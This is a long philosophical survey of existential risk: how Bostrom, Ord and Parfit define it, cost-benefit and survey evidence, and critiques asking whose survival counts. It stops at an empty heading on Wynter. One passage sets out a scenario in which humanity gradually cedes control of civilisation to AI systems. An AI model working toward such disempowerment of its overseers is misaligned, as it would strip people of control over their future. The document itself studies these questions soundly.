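# Whose survival counts in talk of existential risk: the critiques and the replies

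## What existential risk is a risk to

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its present meaning in 2002, and a small academic field has grown up around it, with research centres at Oxford (now closed) and Cambridge. Most people in the field take a species-level focus, judging a catastrophe first by whether humanity as a whole survives it and can recover.

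Scholars in critical theory, Black and Indigenous studies, international relations and animal ethics object to that focus. They suspect that "humanity" in this literature means some humans more than others, and that the loss of whole peoples and other species counts for little. Defenders answer that extinction would destroy every people. Much of the dispute depends on what "existential", "humanity" and "survive" mean, and even people who work on existential risk do not all use these words the same way.

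### Bostrom's grid

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) measured the seriousness of any risk along three dimensions: scope (the size of the group at risk), intensity (how badly each member would fare), and probability. Leaving probability aside, he made a grid of three scopes and two intensities and put an example in every cell except the last.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
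| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X: existential risk |

A "terminal" outcome either annihilates its targets or cripples them permanently, so that they lose most of their chance of the sort of life they aspire to. For one person, Bostrom's examples include severe permanent brain injury and a lifetime in prison. For a group, he gives permanent enslavement and genocide, which he notes wiped out several American Indian nations. Existential risk is the same idea at the largest scale. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, compares a humanity that survives with its future destroyed to a person serving a life sentence.

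Bostrom uses "endurable" to mean only that the population can recover from the damage or find some way to cope with it. He says outright that this does not make the damage acceptable. A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be endurable in the global row, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He adds that the same events could be terminal for persecuted ethnic groups. One event can therefore belong in two cells, depending on whose survival is being considered. Similarly, he does not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as an existential risk, though he says it is perhaps a local terminal risk for the cities most likely to be targets.

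These passages led to the later objection that the grid belittles genocide. In 2002 Bostrom used the grid mainly to sort risks into kinds. By 2013 he was also using it to rank them. He wrote that, with probability held constant, risks become more serious towards the corner that contains existential risk.

### The definitions of 2013 and 2020

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) reworded the definition. It now covered any threat of the "premature extinction" of intelligent life from Earth, and any threat to destroy, drastically and for good, that life's potential for "desirable future development".

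In the new definition, extinction is "premature" if it comes before technological maturity, Bostrom's name for a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum possible. If humanity realised a good part of its potential and died out only with the heat death of the universe, he would call that an existential success. The word "desirable" adds a value judgement, and Bostrom concedes that this makes the concept of existential risk partly evaluative.

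His four classes of existential catastrophe show how far the idea reaches past extinction:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there.
- Flawed realisation: humanity gets there in a way that wastes most of the value it could have had, and cannot put this right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects and later loses them for good.

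In one form of stagnation, "plateauing", progress levels off permanently, perhaps somewhat above where it stands today. This requires no disaster, and nobody has to die early. Bostrom nonetheless holds that the three classes other than extinction are comparable to it in seriousness, because nearly all of the possible future is lost in each of them.

He also redrew the grid. Severity now ran from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, and scope ran from personal, local and global up to "trans-generational" and "pan-generational". "Pan-generational" means affecting humanity over all or almost all future generations. An existential risk is at least crushing and at least pan-generational. The scale therefore includes duration only for risks that already affect the whole world. The destruction of a people also affects every later generation that people would have had, but it counts as local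 on this scale because "pan-generational" refers to the generations of humanity as a whole.

Bostrom defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens*, where "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He does so because he sees nothing to suggest that "the biological species concept tracks what we have reason to value". If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, that need not be a catastrophe and might be very good, and permanently preventing such a change might itself be a catastrophe. His account overlaps here with transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to exceed their present biological limits. The Future of Humanity Institute extended the point to a humanity that merges with intelligent machines or replaces itself with them, provided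 that the new beings' quality of life is not far worse than ours. The place of animals in this account, and of machines that nobody would call descendants, is disputed separately.

Taken literally, Bostrom's phrase covers too much. If humans died out and another intelligent species evolved on Earth ten million years later, the phrase would include that species. Bostrom allows that this could happen but still counts the premature loss of humanity as an existential catastrophe, partly because the new species might lack the qualities we have reason to value. In its commentary on the definitions, *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Convergence Analysis prefers humanity "or its descendants", which excludes the unrelated species.

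The definition now most widely used is shorter. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens this. He writes in the introduction that extinction is only the most obvious way to lose that potential. A civilisation could also collapse and never recover, or survive but be locked into a terrible form with little or no value.

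Convergence Analysis quotes at length Ord's reason for saying "humanity". He thinks other beings count too, but humans are the only ones we know of who respond to moral reasons, so if they fail, the capacity to push the world towards what is best or just would be lost. He also includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agent that humans create. He uses the word mainly for those who act, and the wider group who gain or lose by their actions includes other animals.

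Some people in the field follow neither man. In 2015 Émile Torres, who later became one of the field's best-known critics, pointed out in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that writers more often used the term for plain extinction. The Cambridge centre's website at the time described an existential risk as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys a further disagreement, about whether the loss that matters is a loss of potential or of expected value, meaning the value of the possible futures weighted by how likely each one is. An event might make a splendid future extremely unlikely but still possible in principle, which would drastically reduce expected value without destroying the potential.

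### Global catastrophic risk

The related term global catastrophic risk is looser. *Extinction of the human species*, a journal review of what could cause extinction, notes that it has no single precise definition. People generally use it for events that could seriously damage human well-being across the world and might threaten civilisation. It depends on how much harm an event does, while existential risk depends on whether humanity can recover. The 1918 influenza pandemic was a global catastrophe that killed, on one common estimate, between 3 and 6 per cent of everyone alive, but humanity recovered from it.

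Extinction and unrecoverable collapse are existential risks that also count as the worst global catastrophic risks. A plateau is an existential risk too, but it fits badly among global catastrophes because it may harm no one who is alive to see it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe another awkward case, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until humanity permanently loses any real influence over where civilisation is going. They count this as an existential endpoint and note that it could come about gradually, with the species alive and materially prosperous throughout. They distinguish it from extinction, which they define strictly as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*.

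In *Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of their critical book *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) report that most scholars in the field have stopped insisting on total extinction as the standard and have moved the discussion towards global catastrophic risk. This broader term covers disasters that most people survive, but it does not by itself cover the end of a single people, because the damage still has to be global.

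### Four ways for humanity to survive

Finneron-Burns observes in *'Humanity'* that philosophers who discuss extinction use the word "humanity" in many ways, without clear agreement on its meaning. "Extinction" is also ambiguous. Torres, in Salon (2023), counts at least six distinct types of extinction that humanity could undergo, though for most people the word means that *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and for ever.

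For the dispute over existential risk, four senses of "humanity survives" matter most. It can mean that the people now alive live on. It can mean that *Homo sapiens* continues, whoever its members happen to be. It can mean that some line of intelligent beings descended from us continues, human or not. And it can mean that a valuable future remains possible. In ordinary times these go together closely enough that nobody needs to choose. (The philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everybody gets its force from the gap between the people now alive and the species.)

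Suppose a virus makes every human being permanently sterile but does no other harm. Everyone alive lives out a normal lifespan, so the present population survives in the only way any population does. About a century later the last of them dies, and *Homo sapiens* is extinct. Suppose also that the last generation builds machines that can speak, do science and hand on a culture, and that these machines keep going after the last human dies. Humanity then still has intelligent descendants, and may have them for a very long time.

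Whether a valuable future has survived depends on whether the machines are conscious. If they are, and they live well, Bostrom's definitions give no reason to say that an existential catastrophe has happened, even though every human being is dead. If they have no experiences, the future is wealthy and capable but "in a relevant sense uninhabited", which Bostrom gives as an example of flawed realisation and would count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who defines humanity as *Homo sapiens* would say that it had died out in both cases.

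The species can also outlast what people value in it. Finneron-Burns imagines a "Stupid Virus" that removes everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* continues to breed, but complex language, art and science stop. In her "Last Man Standing" case, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. She thinks most people would say in both cases that humans continue to exist but humanity does not. That probably captures what worries people who write on existential risk, but it less clearly captures what worries everyone else. Someone who cares about human beings for their own sake, whatever their intelligence, may think a planet of happy people who cannot reason is much better than an empty one.

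None of the four senses includes the survival of a people, meaning the continued existence of a group as a group. All four could hold in a world where a language has lost its last speaker and a nation has lost its land and institutions. A people can cease to exist even if all its members live on, scattered among others.

Critics focus on this gap. They ask who belongs to the humanity whose survival concerns Bostrom and Ord, who chose the test of survival, and which losses that test fails to count. Schuster and Woods raise these questions about Bostrom's grid, and draw on the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte, whose 2018 essay on the Anthropocene describes Indigenous peoples as already living after an apocalypse. Some of the theory comes from older work that was not about existential risk. Sylvia Wynter's 2003 essay on the "overrepresentation of Man" argues that one Western conception of the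 human is treated as if it were the human itself, and Judith Butler's *Precarious Life* (2004) asks whose deaths the public counts as a loss. In 2020 Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury applied similar arguments to talk of the end of the world. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the field's assumptions from within it in *Democratising Risk*, and in 2023 Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry asked in the journal *Global Policy* whether security measures taken for humanity's sake might instead serve the interests of the powerful.

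## The case for taking the species as the unit

Much of the case for judging catastrophes by whether humanity survives goes back to the last two pages of a long book on ethics and personal identity. There Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked his readers to compare three outcomes:

1. The world stays at peace.
2. Nuclear war breaks out and 99% of people die.
3. Nuclear war breaks out and everybody dies.

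### Parfit's comparison

Parfit compared three outcomes, which were peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Almost everyone will agree that the second is worse than the first and that the third is the worst. Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to pick the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

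If only deaths count, the majority is plainly right. A war that killed 99% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would leave about 82 million alive. Killing them too would add about 1% to the death toll.

Parfit disagreed with the majority because of the time that lies ahead. The Earth, he wrote, will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If some people survive the war and rebuild, nearly all of civilised history may still be to come. If nobody survives, there will be no more of it. He compared this possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed. (Five thousand years out of a billion works out at about four-tenths of a second.)

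Parfit thought two groups would accept his view. Classical utilitarians would, because they care about the total sum of happiness and nearly all the happiness there could be lies in the future. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already called the destruction of mankind the greatest of conceivable crimes for this reason. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness, but cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards "a wholly just world-wide community", and expects the highest achievements in these to come in later centuries. Parfit's critics tend to overlook this second group. Someone who thinks most of the world's peoples have been treated unjustly, and who hopes for better, has reason to dread extinction on the same grounds, because the injustice could then never be put right.

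Parfit's conclusion assumes that the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, because otherwise that war would itself be an existential catastrophe and the second gap would shrink. It also assumes that the future would be worth having, and that it is a loss if good lives never happen, even though nobody exists to miss them. Parfit had argued at length that ethics needs an impersonal principle of this kind, about the quality and quantity of lives rather than what is good or bad for particular people. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?*, disagreed strongly with his case for greater impersonality, and the dispute has never been settled. Anyone who thinks an outcome can be bad only by being bad for someone will compare the outcomes by the number of dead and find the second gap small.

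The comparison also leaves out peoples. If the 99% war killed evenly, a people of 10,000 would have about 100 members left, and a people of 50 would probably have none. Someone who cares about the survival of peoples could think the first gap is enormous even if they accept everything Parfit says about time. Parfit could agree and still hold that the second gap is bigger, because the third outcome also destroys every people that might have recovered and prevents new ones from forming.

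### Counting only people now alive

Defenders have another argument for people unmoved by the loss of future generations. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,200 of them in expectation, meaning on average over many repeats of the same gamble.

Counting future people makes the figure far larger. In 2013 Bostrom gave 10<sup>16</sup> future lives as a conservative estimate of humanity's potential, and one millionth of that is 10 billion. The argument from present lives leaves out nearly all of these lives. But it does not depend on any view about whether it is good to bring more happy people into existence, or on longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority.

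Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, develop the idea into a full cost-benefit case for the United States government. They begin with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% over a decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they expect the world population to stay under 9 billion until 2035. Each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

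Next they cost a set of precautions. These include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over the decade and the benefit at a cut of at least 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a global catastrophe. The rest is arithmetic:

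- A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of the catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit falls to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

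About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the measures pass the test even if nobody else counts. Under assumptions they think more realistic, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

The 0.1-point figure is the most open to doubt. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They offer this as a judgement rather than a measurement. On their cautious assumptions, the measures would still break even at about 0.06 points, so the estimate could be somewhat too high without changing their conclusion. They also assume that everyone is equally likely to die. That is true by definition if everybody dies, but it may be quite false of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people out of 9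 billion.

A bigger difficulty for anyone defending the species as the unit is that arguments from present lives give extinction no special place. Cutting the risk of a war that kills everyone by one in a million saves 8,200 present lives in expectation. Cutting the risk of a war that kills 99% by the same amount saves 8,118. On this reckoning, Parfit's second gap is worth 82 lives. Present lives are therefore a good reason to spend money on preventing the things that could cause extinction, but a poor reason to rank extinction far above everything else.

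Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument "overshoots", because a government that acted on it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its living citizens for tiny reductions in existential risk, which voters would not accept. They expect a policy guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis to cut existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one. The two approaches differ most clearly over refuges, which would do little for most people now alive but could help civilisation recover. They propose that longtermists persuade the public to want such things, and that governments then pay for as much as the public is willing to fund.

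### The death of everyone includes every people

Defenders dispute the charge that concern with extinction leaves marginalised peoples out. They argue that extinction would kill every people, including those with the least power and the worst history of being killed by others. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, notes in its summary of Parfit's comparison that only the third outcome kills everyone alive. Some peoples might survive the 99% war, but in the third outcome none would be left to recover its land or bring back its language.

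Because extinction would kill everyone, the benefit of preventing it is spread unusually evenly. A new hospital helps the people who live near it, and a trade agreement helps some industries at the expense of others. Lowering the chance of extinction reduces every living person's risk of dying that way by the same amount, whatever their nationality or income.

So every people has a stake in avoiding extinction, but that doesn't mean every people should care about the same risks. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* includes a table of Ord's estimates, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and about 1 in 1,000 from climate change. A nation whose islands lie two metres above the sea could accept both numbers and still put climate change first, because it might lose its whole territory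 even if humanity as a whole carried on.

It also does not follow that a people should accept harm from someone else's precautions. A people can end because everyone dies or because it alone is destroyed, and its total risk is the sum of the two. Suppose that over the next century a small nation faces a 5% chance of the first and a 30% chance of the second. These numbers are invented, though not absurd for a small group with insecure land. A large project then cuts the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, but it takes over part of the nation's territory and raises the chance that the nation alone is destroyed by 1 point. The project makes every other people 0.1 points safer, but it raises this nation's total risk by 0.9 points. If the survival of humanity is the main test, the project looks excellent. The nation's members could still be right to refuse it, even if they accept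 that extinction would kill them too.

A defender can reply that this complaint is about unfair projects, and that the goal doesn't require projects to be unfair. Shulman and Thornley's programme would not obviously be unfair, since American taxpayers would pay for it and the rest of the world would get much of the protection free. But the defender then needs a separate principle of fairness, because the fact that extinction includes everyone gives no guidance on how to share the costs.

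The argument is also narrower than the concept of existential risk. It works for extinction in the plain sense, but not for a permanent plateau, which every people could survive. It is also hard to reconcile with Bostrom's willingness to accept flourishing machines as humanity's successors, since every human people would then be gone. Anyone who relies on the inclusion of every people therefore has to mean *Homo sapiens* by "humanity" and give up part of the broader definition.

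### Reasons that do not add up lives

Billions of people are going to die whether or not humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference if humanity survives seems to be that others will outlive them. There are several answers to why that should matter so much, and some do not depend on how many future lives there could be.

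Ord offered several of these in *The Precipice*, alongside his appeal to the future. The first is the harm to people alive now. The second is a debt to the past. Each generation inherits knowledge, institutions and art from people it can never repay except by passing that inheritance on, so a generation that let everything end would fail in its duty to all the earlier ones. The third concerns character. Ord treats humanity as something like a single agent and finds it reckless and impatient, like an adolescent with dangerous new powers. Lastly, there may be no other intelligent life, in which case human extinction would remove the only beings able to understand the universe or act morally within it.

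These reasons are not equally strong. The appeal to the past should persuade many people who don't care about utilitarian calculations, and it extends naturally to reparations, which would never be paid if humanity went extinct. The appeal to character works only if humanity as a whole can be prudent or reckless, but a few governments and companies take most of the risks. The cosmic argument depends on whether there are minds elsewhere in the universe, which nobody knows. Hear This Idea notes that Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one other planet in the solar system was inhabited, and that many earlier thinkers believed the heavens were full of minds. If they had been right, human extinction would still have been a disaster for humans, but it would have mattered much less on a cosmic scale.

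The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave a different kind of reason in lectures that became the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). By "afterlife" he means other people going on living after one's own death. He asks us to imagine that we will each live out our full lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. Scheffler expects most of us to be appalled, and to find that much of what we do has lost its point. There would be little reason to look for a cancer cure that might take decades to find, and he suspects that many people would also lose heart for writing books or having children. In a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humanity becomes infertile. Scheffler expects people to despair in this case too, even though nobody dies early and nobody's children or grandchildren are killed.

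Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* quotes Scheffler's conclusion that "the survival of humanity matters to us more" than we tend to suppose, and our own survival less. He does not deny that people are terrified of dying, but he claims that the imminent disappearance of the human race would do more than our own deaths to stop us from finding other things worthwhile. This is partly a prediction about how people would react, and some would surely carry on as before. If he is broadly right, however, extinction would be bad for people who already exist, starting as soon as they knew it was coming.

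Johann Frick instead argued in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity has "final value", meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not just for what it does for anyone. He thinks the right response to such value is to cherish humanity and keep it going. Finneron-Burns reports that he locates this value in capacities such as language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons and a sense of history. Frick adds that the reason to preserve humanity is a reason to see it flourish, not to prolong it in misery.

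Frick's view avoids an awkward result of adding up lives. If what matters is the number of happy people, many trillions of people who all live at once and then die out are as good as the same number spread over millions of years. Frick replies that one can cherish something without wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns thinks this reply fails when applied to humans. The Great Sphinx at Giza can be preserved without building more Sphinxes, but humans die, so if respect for the value of humans never calls for making more of them, it is compatible with letting them die out. Frick has told her that he does not intend this. She suggests that humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if someone keeps planting trees. That seems a reasonable repair, though it leaves open how many people must be alive for humanity to count as surviving.

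Scheffler's and Frick's reasons also apply to groups within the species. If a woman spends her life recording and teaching her grandmother's language and its last speakers die out, her work may lose its point in the way Scheffler describes, even with eight billion other people alive. And if humanity has final value because of its capacity for culture and its sense of history, as Frick argues, it is hard to see why a particular culture with its own history should have none. Both arguments give everyone a reason to care about human extinction, but they also support the critics' claim that the end of a people is a loss in its own right. Only the argument from the size of the future makes the survival of the species matter so much more than the survival of any group within it.

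### Who could complain about extinction?

Finneron-Burns starts from contractualism, which she takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this view, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. The objection has to come from an individual on their own behalf. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), she asked who could object to a principle that allowed humanity to end.

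People who would never be born have no complaint, she argued, because they never exist to make one. The disappearance of civilisation and intelligent life is not in itself grounds for complaint either, because it is not a loss to any particular person. The only remaining objections concern harm to people who exist: pain, early death, and the distress of knowing that nothing will come after them. Killing everyone would therefore be a monstrous wrong, for the same reason that killing anyone is wrong. But if everyone freely decided to have no children, and nobody suffered for it, the resulting extinction would not be wrong under contractualism.

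Scheffler's reason fits this framework fairly well, because the loss he describes falls on living people. Parfit's does not, because a contractualist considers objections one person at a time and does not add up lives, present or future. The unit is then the individual, which will not satisfy people who speak for the species or for a nation.

In a paper published after his death, Parfit (2017) rejected this way of thinking. He considered the principle that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one, which implies that we would do nothing wrong "if we all chose to have no children, thereby ending human history". He thought that deeply mistaken, given what our successors might achieve over the next million or billion years. Someone who shares Finneron-Burns's view can accept the implication. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek point out that she and Frick both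 start from the assumption that never existing cannot harm merely possible people, who therefore have no claim to come into existence. They raise objections to the arguments built on this assumption.

Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial ones, which will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons are likely in time to favour ending it. Our descendants might then face a tragic conflict between their loyalty to one another and an impartial duty to end the species. Parfit, by contrast, placed nearly all the value in the far future.

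### What happens when researchers ask the public

Parfit guessed that most people would disagree with him about the two differences. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested this. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad. The researchers then gave other participants a version of Parfit's three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked the outcomes, and those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

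The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. One replaced humans with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. The "salience" version included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a statement that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not the larger. In the "utopia" version, survival led to a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

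| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Salience | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 participants, the American sample had 855, and the student sample had 196. The researchers recruited only 71 specialists, through an effective altruism newsletter and related online groups, so the exact percentages for that group mean little. But the contrast is too large to be an accident. Within the two public samples, every difference from the plain question was statistically significant except the one for sterility among Americans.

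Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long run. They suggest that more reflection might bring people closer to Parfit's view, and note that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The salience results give this only partial support. Participants in that version were told something close to Parfit's argument, yet half of the British and three-fifths of the Americans still thought the first gap was greater. The utopia results are mostly due to how the outcomes were described, since both surviving worlds end up perfect and only the third outcome loses that future. Even so, between a quarter and a third of the public still disagreed with Parfit. Lack of reflection does not explain all of this disagreement.

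*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), a newer set of studies in the United States and China, finds the same mixture of concern and restraint. About two-thirds of the Americans and 70% of the Chinese participants said that extinction within a hundred years would be bad. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. When asked about extinction on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another group of Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

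Failure to compare the stakes does not seem to fully explain people's priorities. Coleman and colleagues prompted the comparison by first asking how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Participants then set a much lower threshold for extinction, with the median falling from 20% to 9.5%, but their choices between preventing extinction and paying for things like healthcare and education hardly changed. A ten- to fifteen-minute lesson in expected-value reasoning did not change people's priorities either.

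## The argument that "humanity" stands for some humans

Defenders of the species-level focus say that it leaves nobody out, because extinction would wipe out every people. Some critics think it includes everyone in name only, because writers on existential risk have one kind of human being in mind when they say "humanity". According to these critics, the writers count everybody else among the dead but overlook them when deciding what is worth saving.

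### Højme on the lives that drop out

Højme (2019) gives the most abstract version of the case in *Whose Survival?*. He takes Bostrom's position to rest on the grid of risks, Parfit's comparison of the two wars, and Bostrom's "maxipok" rule. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

Bostrom presents maxipok as a rule of thumb. Højme suspects this is a way of protecting it from criticism, since the rule seems to come out best in any comparison. He points to Bostrom's warning against frittering away scarce altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

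Højme then borrows an argument from *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1944), by the German philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer. In outline, it goes like this:

1. The Enlightenment set out to free people from fear and myth by bringing everything within the reach of reason.
2. To do so, it sorted particular things under general categories and treated mathematics as the final authority. It absorbed or threw away whatever did not fit.
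3. The categories and calculations became as hard to question as the old myths, so the Enlightenment turned into a myth itself.
4. Transhumanism descends from the Enlightenment, as Bostrom says in his own history of the movement. It has a general category, "Earth-originating intelligent life", and an authoritative calculation, which it takes from Parfit.
5. Transhumanism is therefore a myth too, and the lives that people actually lead drop out of it.

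The conclusion is hasty. A calculation might work like a myth if nobody dared to check it, but philosophers regularly check this one. Contractualists reject it, and Parfit expected most readers to disagree with him. Højme's stronger claim is that existential risk loses its claim to priority if Parfit's view of future lives is wrong. The argument from present lives would still hold, but it gives extinction only slightly more weight than a war that kills 99% of people.

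Højme also misstates Parfit, who compared extinction with the loss of 99% of humanity and did not call extinction infinitely worse. Højme gives the figure as 99.9% and attributes to Parfit the view that extinction is "infinitely worse", so that humanity ought to avoid it "at all costs".

The word "infinitely" matters much more than the extra decimal place. Even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite loss, so it would justify sacrificing a whole people to make extinction a trillionth less likely. Parfit's view has no such consequence, because a billion years of civilisation is an enormous but finite good. But the correction helps Bostrom less than it might seem, because on his own conservative estimate of future lives, even a one-in-a-million cut in the risk outweighs the lives of everyone now alive. A finite value could still lead to most of the harm Højme fears.

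### Lives that nobody would grieve

Højme's second source is a lecture that Judith Butler gave in 2012 on receiving the Adorno Prize. A life is grievable, in Butler's sense, if others would treat its end as a loss. For Butler, the ungrievable include people who cannot count on food, shelter or help from any institution. Butler adds that people can survive without being able to live their lives, and that survival on such terms may not seem worth it. Højme concludes that Bostrom's project has no concern for these people.

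The argument that "humanity" stands for only some humans is plainly wrong in one respect, because when Bostrom or Parfit counts the victims of extinction, a destitute person counts exactly as much as a president. But counting lives this way misses the condition that Butler describes. A billion people could go on living without security for another thousand years, and humanity would still pass a test of survival.

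Højme considers one answer that Bostrom might give. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses how a very capable AI could acquire good values if nobody knows how to write them down. One proposal, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to have the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The people whose wishes it starts from form the "extrapolation base". Bostrom says that leaving someone out of the base does not mean disregarding their wishes and well-being, since those inside may want outsiders treated well. He concedes that the insiders' interests might fare better than the outsiders'.

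Højme replies that this "does not pass muster". If some people never come under the universal category, he says, nobody can claim to have acknowledged what they want.

People excluded from a decision are not always neglected, since parents look after small children who have no vote. But adults deciding for other adults have a bad record. Husbands once claimed to represent their wives at the ballot box, and colonial governments claimed to act for the people they ruled. This record makes Bostrom's concession important. Still, the proposal need not leave out any living person, because Yudkowsky meant the base to be humanity as a whole. Højme's objection applies with full force only to a narrower base, such as the wishes of the company that built the machine.

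Højme has another objection, which a wider base would not remove. Bostrom suggests letting humans review the machine's conclusions before it acts on them, to catch disastrous mistakes. Højme points out that this brings back the original problem, because the reviewers are fallible, they disagree about values, and somebody has to choose them.

### Too few spacecraft

Højme ends with a thought experiment in which an asteroid will hit the Earth in six months, and humanity can survive only by sending spacecraft with few seats to start a colony elsewhere. He thinks it would be too optimistic to expect the passengers to represent the diversity of humankind. They would mostly be people with the money, power or connections to get aboard. He recalls that governments in the Cold War planned to save royalty, officials and senior officers first.

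This is hard to dispute as a prediction. Suppose that 100 people escape and the other 8.2 billion die. If the survivors can rebuild, the event is not an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, even though almost all of the world's peoples are gone.

This doesn't mean that the spacecraft should stay on the ground, since everybody would then die and the poor would be no better off. The problem is that maxipok gives little guidance on who should board. It supports choosing a crew with useful skills and varied genes, which might rule out a ship full of executives. But it gives no reason to choose between two crews with equal chances, even if one consists of billionaires' children and the other of people drawn by lot from the whole world. Most people would think that choice mattered a great deal, and to explain why, they would have to add some idea of fairness, which maxipok allows.

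### Whether a universal category must exclude anyone

These examples rest on a general claim about concepts. Højme quotes Adorno's remark that "objects do not go into their concepts without leaving a remainder", and infers that universal concepts such as human rights and Earth-originating intelligent life show themselves to be untrue.

Adorno's remark could mean that no general word captures everything about the things it covers. "Mammal" leaves out what makes a whale different from a bat, but the whale is still a mammal, so nothing is excluded. Or the remark could mean that some individuals fall outside the category altogether, so that others feel free to mistreat them. This has happened to human beings repeatedly, because particular people drew the boundary of "human" in a particular place. A critic therefore has to show where a given writer draws it. Højme moves from the harmless claim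 to the serious one without showing this. Bostrom's boundary is, if anything, unusually wide, since it includes all human peoples and possibly machines.

People excluded from "humanity" have often appealed to the universal category. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, argued in an 1854 lecture that Black people belonged to the one human family and had all the same rights as its other members. Butler's idea also relies on a universal claim, because it is unjust that some deaths go ungrieved only if every life deserves grief.

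Højme is right about how categories are used in decisions. Even if a category excludes nobody, a decision based on it can ignore nearly everything that distinguishes the people it includes.

### Wynter's "Man"

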